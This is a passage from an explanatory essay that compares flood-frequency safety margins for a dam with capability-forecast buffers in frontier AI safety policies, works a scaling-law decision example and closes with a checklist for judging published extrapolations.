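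Roop-Eckart, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments*, estimated it from 81 years of gauge data, three historical floods and geological evidence covering about 785 years. They compared the log-Pearson Type III distribution, the US standard, with a mixture of two GEV distributions. A mixture makes sense at Pueblo because snowmelt causes most of the yearly peaks there, while rainstorms cause the largest. They also tried three patterns for how a flood rises and falls over three days, since floods with the same peak can deliver different volumes of water.

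| Flood distribution | Return period of overtopping | Expected deaths per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Log-Pearson Type III | 119,000–663,000 years | 0.2–3.2 |
| Mixture of two GEVs | 25,000–44,000 years | 3–15 |

The dam could pass or fail under the standard distribution, depending on the pattern of the flood, but it failed in every case under the mixture. Yet the two distributions give nearly the same 100-year flood. The standard distribution's 1,000-year flood has a return period of about 525 years under the mixture, and for a flood large enough to overtop the dam, the return periods differ by a factor of 5 to 15.

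The mixture fitted the data much better, even after a penalty for its seven constants, but it still underestimated the largest floods in the evidence. Roop-Eckart and colleagues warn against using their figures to judge the actual dam. An earlier study that simulated extreme storms and the river's response concluded that the dam meets the standard. Going from 785 years of evidence to 376,000 years is an extrapolation by a factor of almost 500, and no real flood has tested either method at that range.

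They suggest that better warnings and evacuation plans may be a wiser investment than a more exact estimate. These measures reduce the damage whichever distribution is right. If they cut the deaths from a failure to 25, even a return period of 25,000 years would satisfy the rule.

### Safety buffers for AI models

AI developers set their own margins in frontier safety policies, which describe the tests and safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. A typical policy names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice significant help in making a biological weapon, and calls for safeguards once a model has it. Because developers test only at intervals, they need a warning before a model gains the capability.

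Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for new tests every three months or after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model that barely passed could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the threshold.

Anthropic could not measure that sixfold margin with confidence. In its published policy history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. In October 2024 it also lengthened the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work.

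Whether six months is short enough depends on the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. It would then grow threefold in six months, well within a sixfold buffer. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, or ninefold in six months, so a model could pass one test and cross the threshold before the next. A trigger based on compute would adjust automatically, but it relies on dangerous capabilities rising smoothly with compute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that they "might change suddenly with scale" among its limitations.

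Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Its schedule depends on the calendar and the company's judgement rather than on a multiple of compute. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

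One threshold in the policy depends on a forecast. It is crossed if AI progress runs at double the expected rate and automated research is a plausible cause. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. The baseline matters a great deal. METR's time horizons grew 2.2 times as fast in the fit from 2024 as in the fit from 2019, but only 1.5 times as fast as in the fit from 2023. Using the fastest past rate makes a false alarm less likely but a late alarm more likely.

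Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or change the alert thresholds to keep the buffer adequate. The framework gives no general size for that buffer. When a model triggers an alert, Google assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. That plan may only involve moving the alert threshold if the model is still far from the critical level.

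The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign it to make forecasts and leave safety margins. Working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its safety chapter. Signatories divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached. METR's (2025) template based on the code has a section for these estimates. Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the margin must reflect gaps in the tests and the chance that safeguards will fail. The code leaves the size of the margin to the developer. Signatories must also run lighter tests throughout a model's life.

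Suppose a company sizing such a buffer tests every three months, needs another three months to install safeguards, and measures the danger by time horizon. If horizons double every 131 days, they grow 2.6-fold in those six months. Allowing for a twofold error in measuring the horizon raises the buffer to about fivefold, so for a threshold of 160 hours the alert should come at about 31 hours. With METR's shorter doubling time of 89 days, it should come at about 19 hours. Companies would have to justify the 160 hours separately, since nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at a particular horizon.

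### One decision with two curves

Suppose a developer has training runs up to C = 100, where C is compute in multiples of the smallest run. The earlier curves with floors of 1.5 and 1.8 fit these runs equally well. The developer plans to train a model at C = 1,000 and then one at C = 100,000. At C = 1,000, the curve with the lower floor gives a loss of 1.5 + 1.5 × 1,000^(−0.15), or 2.03.

| | Floor of 1.5 | Floor of 1.8 |
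|---|---|---|
| Loss at C = 1,000 | 2.03 | 2.08 |
| Loss at C = 100,000 | 1.77 | 1.90 |
| C needed for a loss of 2.10 | 450 | 690 |

If the model at C = 1,000 is worth building at any loss up to 2.10, the developer can go ahead despite the uncertainty about the floor, because both curves reach that loss with less compute than that. But if the larger model has to reach 1.85, the decision depends on the floor, because the model meets that target easily with a floor of 1.5 and misses it with a floor of 1.8.

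An intermediate run at C = 10,000 would use a tenth as much compute as the large one. At that scale, the curves predict losses of 1.88 and 1.97. If repeated runs differ by about 1%, that gap is nearly five times the noise, and the measured loss would be closer to the right curve's prediction more than 99% of the time.

To decide whether the test is worth its cost, suppose the large run costs 100 units and the finished model is worth 180 if it reaches the target and 40 if it doesn't. Building the model then gains 80 units or loses 60. If the two curves are equally likely, building straight away gains 10 units on average. If we do the intermediate run first, for 10 units, and build only if the floor looks low, the average gain is 0.5 × 80 − 10, or 30 units.

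Let p be the probability that the floor is 1.5. For a developer who would otherwise build, testing saves 60 units with probability 1 − p, so the test is worthwhile if p is below about 83%. For a developer who would otherwise cancel, testing gains 80 units with probability p, so the test is worthwhile if p is above about 12%. Outside that range, the developer is sure enough to act without testing.

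The model at C = 1,000 provides some of this evidence at no extra cost, since the developer is building it anyway. If the developer starts from even odds, a loss below about 2.04 raises p above 83% and supports going straight to the large run. A loss above about 2.07 supports cancelling the large run. A loss in between supports paying for the run at C = 10,000.

That rule considers only two curves. A loss of 1.95 at C = 1,000 would instead match the curve with no floor, and 2.15 would suggest a break or a badly tuned run. Even a loss of 2.03 would leave an extrapolation factor of 100 to the large model. The run at C = 10,000 is still worth buying if there is more than a one-in-six chance that the large model would miss its target because of something that run could reveal, including a break. Few developers could rule out a chance that high.

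Repeating the run at C = 1,000 also reduces noise. Five runs there would separate these two curves about as well as one at C = 10,000, with half the compute. But they could not reveal a break at higher compute, and if the developer had chosen poor settings, those settings would bias all five runs in the same way.

### Which side is the safe one

For a dam, overestimating the flood is fairly clearly the safer error, because it wastes money but the dam holds. For an AI forecast, the cautious assumption depends on the decision. The developer in the example should budget for the floor of 1.8, because the large model may perform worse than hoped. The people planning its safeguards should assume the floor of 1.5, because a lower loss probably means a more capable model.

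Too much caution can also do harm. If a forecast overstates a model's capabilities, it can delay useful products and direct scarce safety research at a danger that is still years away, while understating them can leave a dangerous model without safeguards. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2026 rewrite dropped that unilateral commitment, and Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a real drawback of stopping, but a company under commercial pressure also has an obvious interest in believing the argument.

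Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for several possible futures and deciding in advance which observations would change the plan. Their examples include AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, or that automates more than half of AI research. Planners can then postpone expensive measures until there is evidence that they are needed, provided the measures can be put in place before the danger arrives.

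### How to judge a published extrapolation

The questions below apply to most published forecasts that extend a curve or a trend. The answers don't add up to a score, because one bad answer can outweigh several good ones.

| Question | Evidence to look for | Raises confidence | Lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone measure the highest points directly? | Raw results, and the number of tasks or runs near the top | Many direct measurements | Estimates, censored values or a test near its ceiling |
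| How far does the forecast reach? | The extrapolation factor, or the years ahead compared with the years of data | A short step from the largest run | A distance the paper doesn't state |
| Do other curves fit as well? | Forecasts from several formulas and floors | Similar answers at the target | One best fit with a narrow band |
| Could the relation change on the way? | Limits on data, changes in training method, shares of compute at both scales | A known cause that stays the same up to the target | A new method or an exhausted input |
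| Has the method predicted larger runs? | Held-out tests, with the forecasts published in advance | Small errors at a similar factor, failures included | A random split, or one success chosen afterwards |
| Does it forecast a rare event? | Test inputs compared with real use | Near misses of every important kind | No failures in a small test |
| Does it project a trend through time? | Fits from several starting dates, and the growth of the causes | Similar rates from each, with a cause that can continue | A rate that depends on the chosen window |
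| Would the error change the decision? | The action that each plausible curve supports | The same action throughout | A different action at either end of the range |

If the method has passed a held-out test at a similar extrapolation factor, the largest error in that test is a reasonable starting point for the margin. Without such a test, the margin should be at least the spread between curves that fit equally well, and wider if a break in the trend is plausible. If every plausible curve supports the same action, a reader can accept the decision without trusting the forecast.
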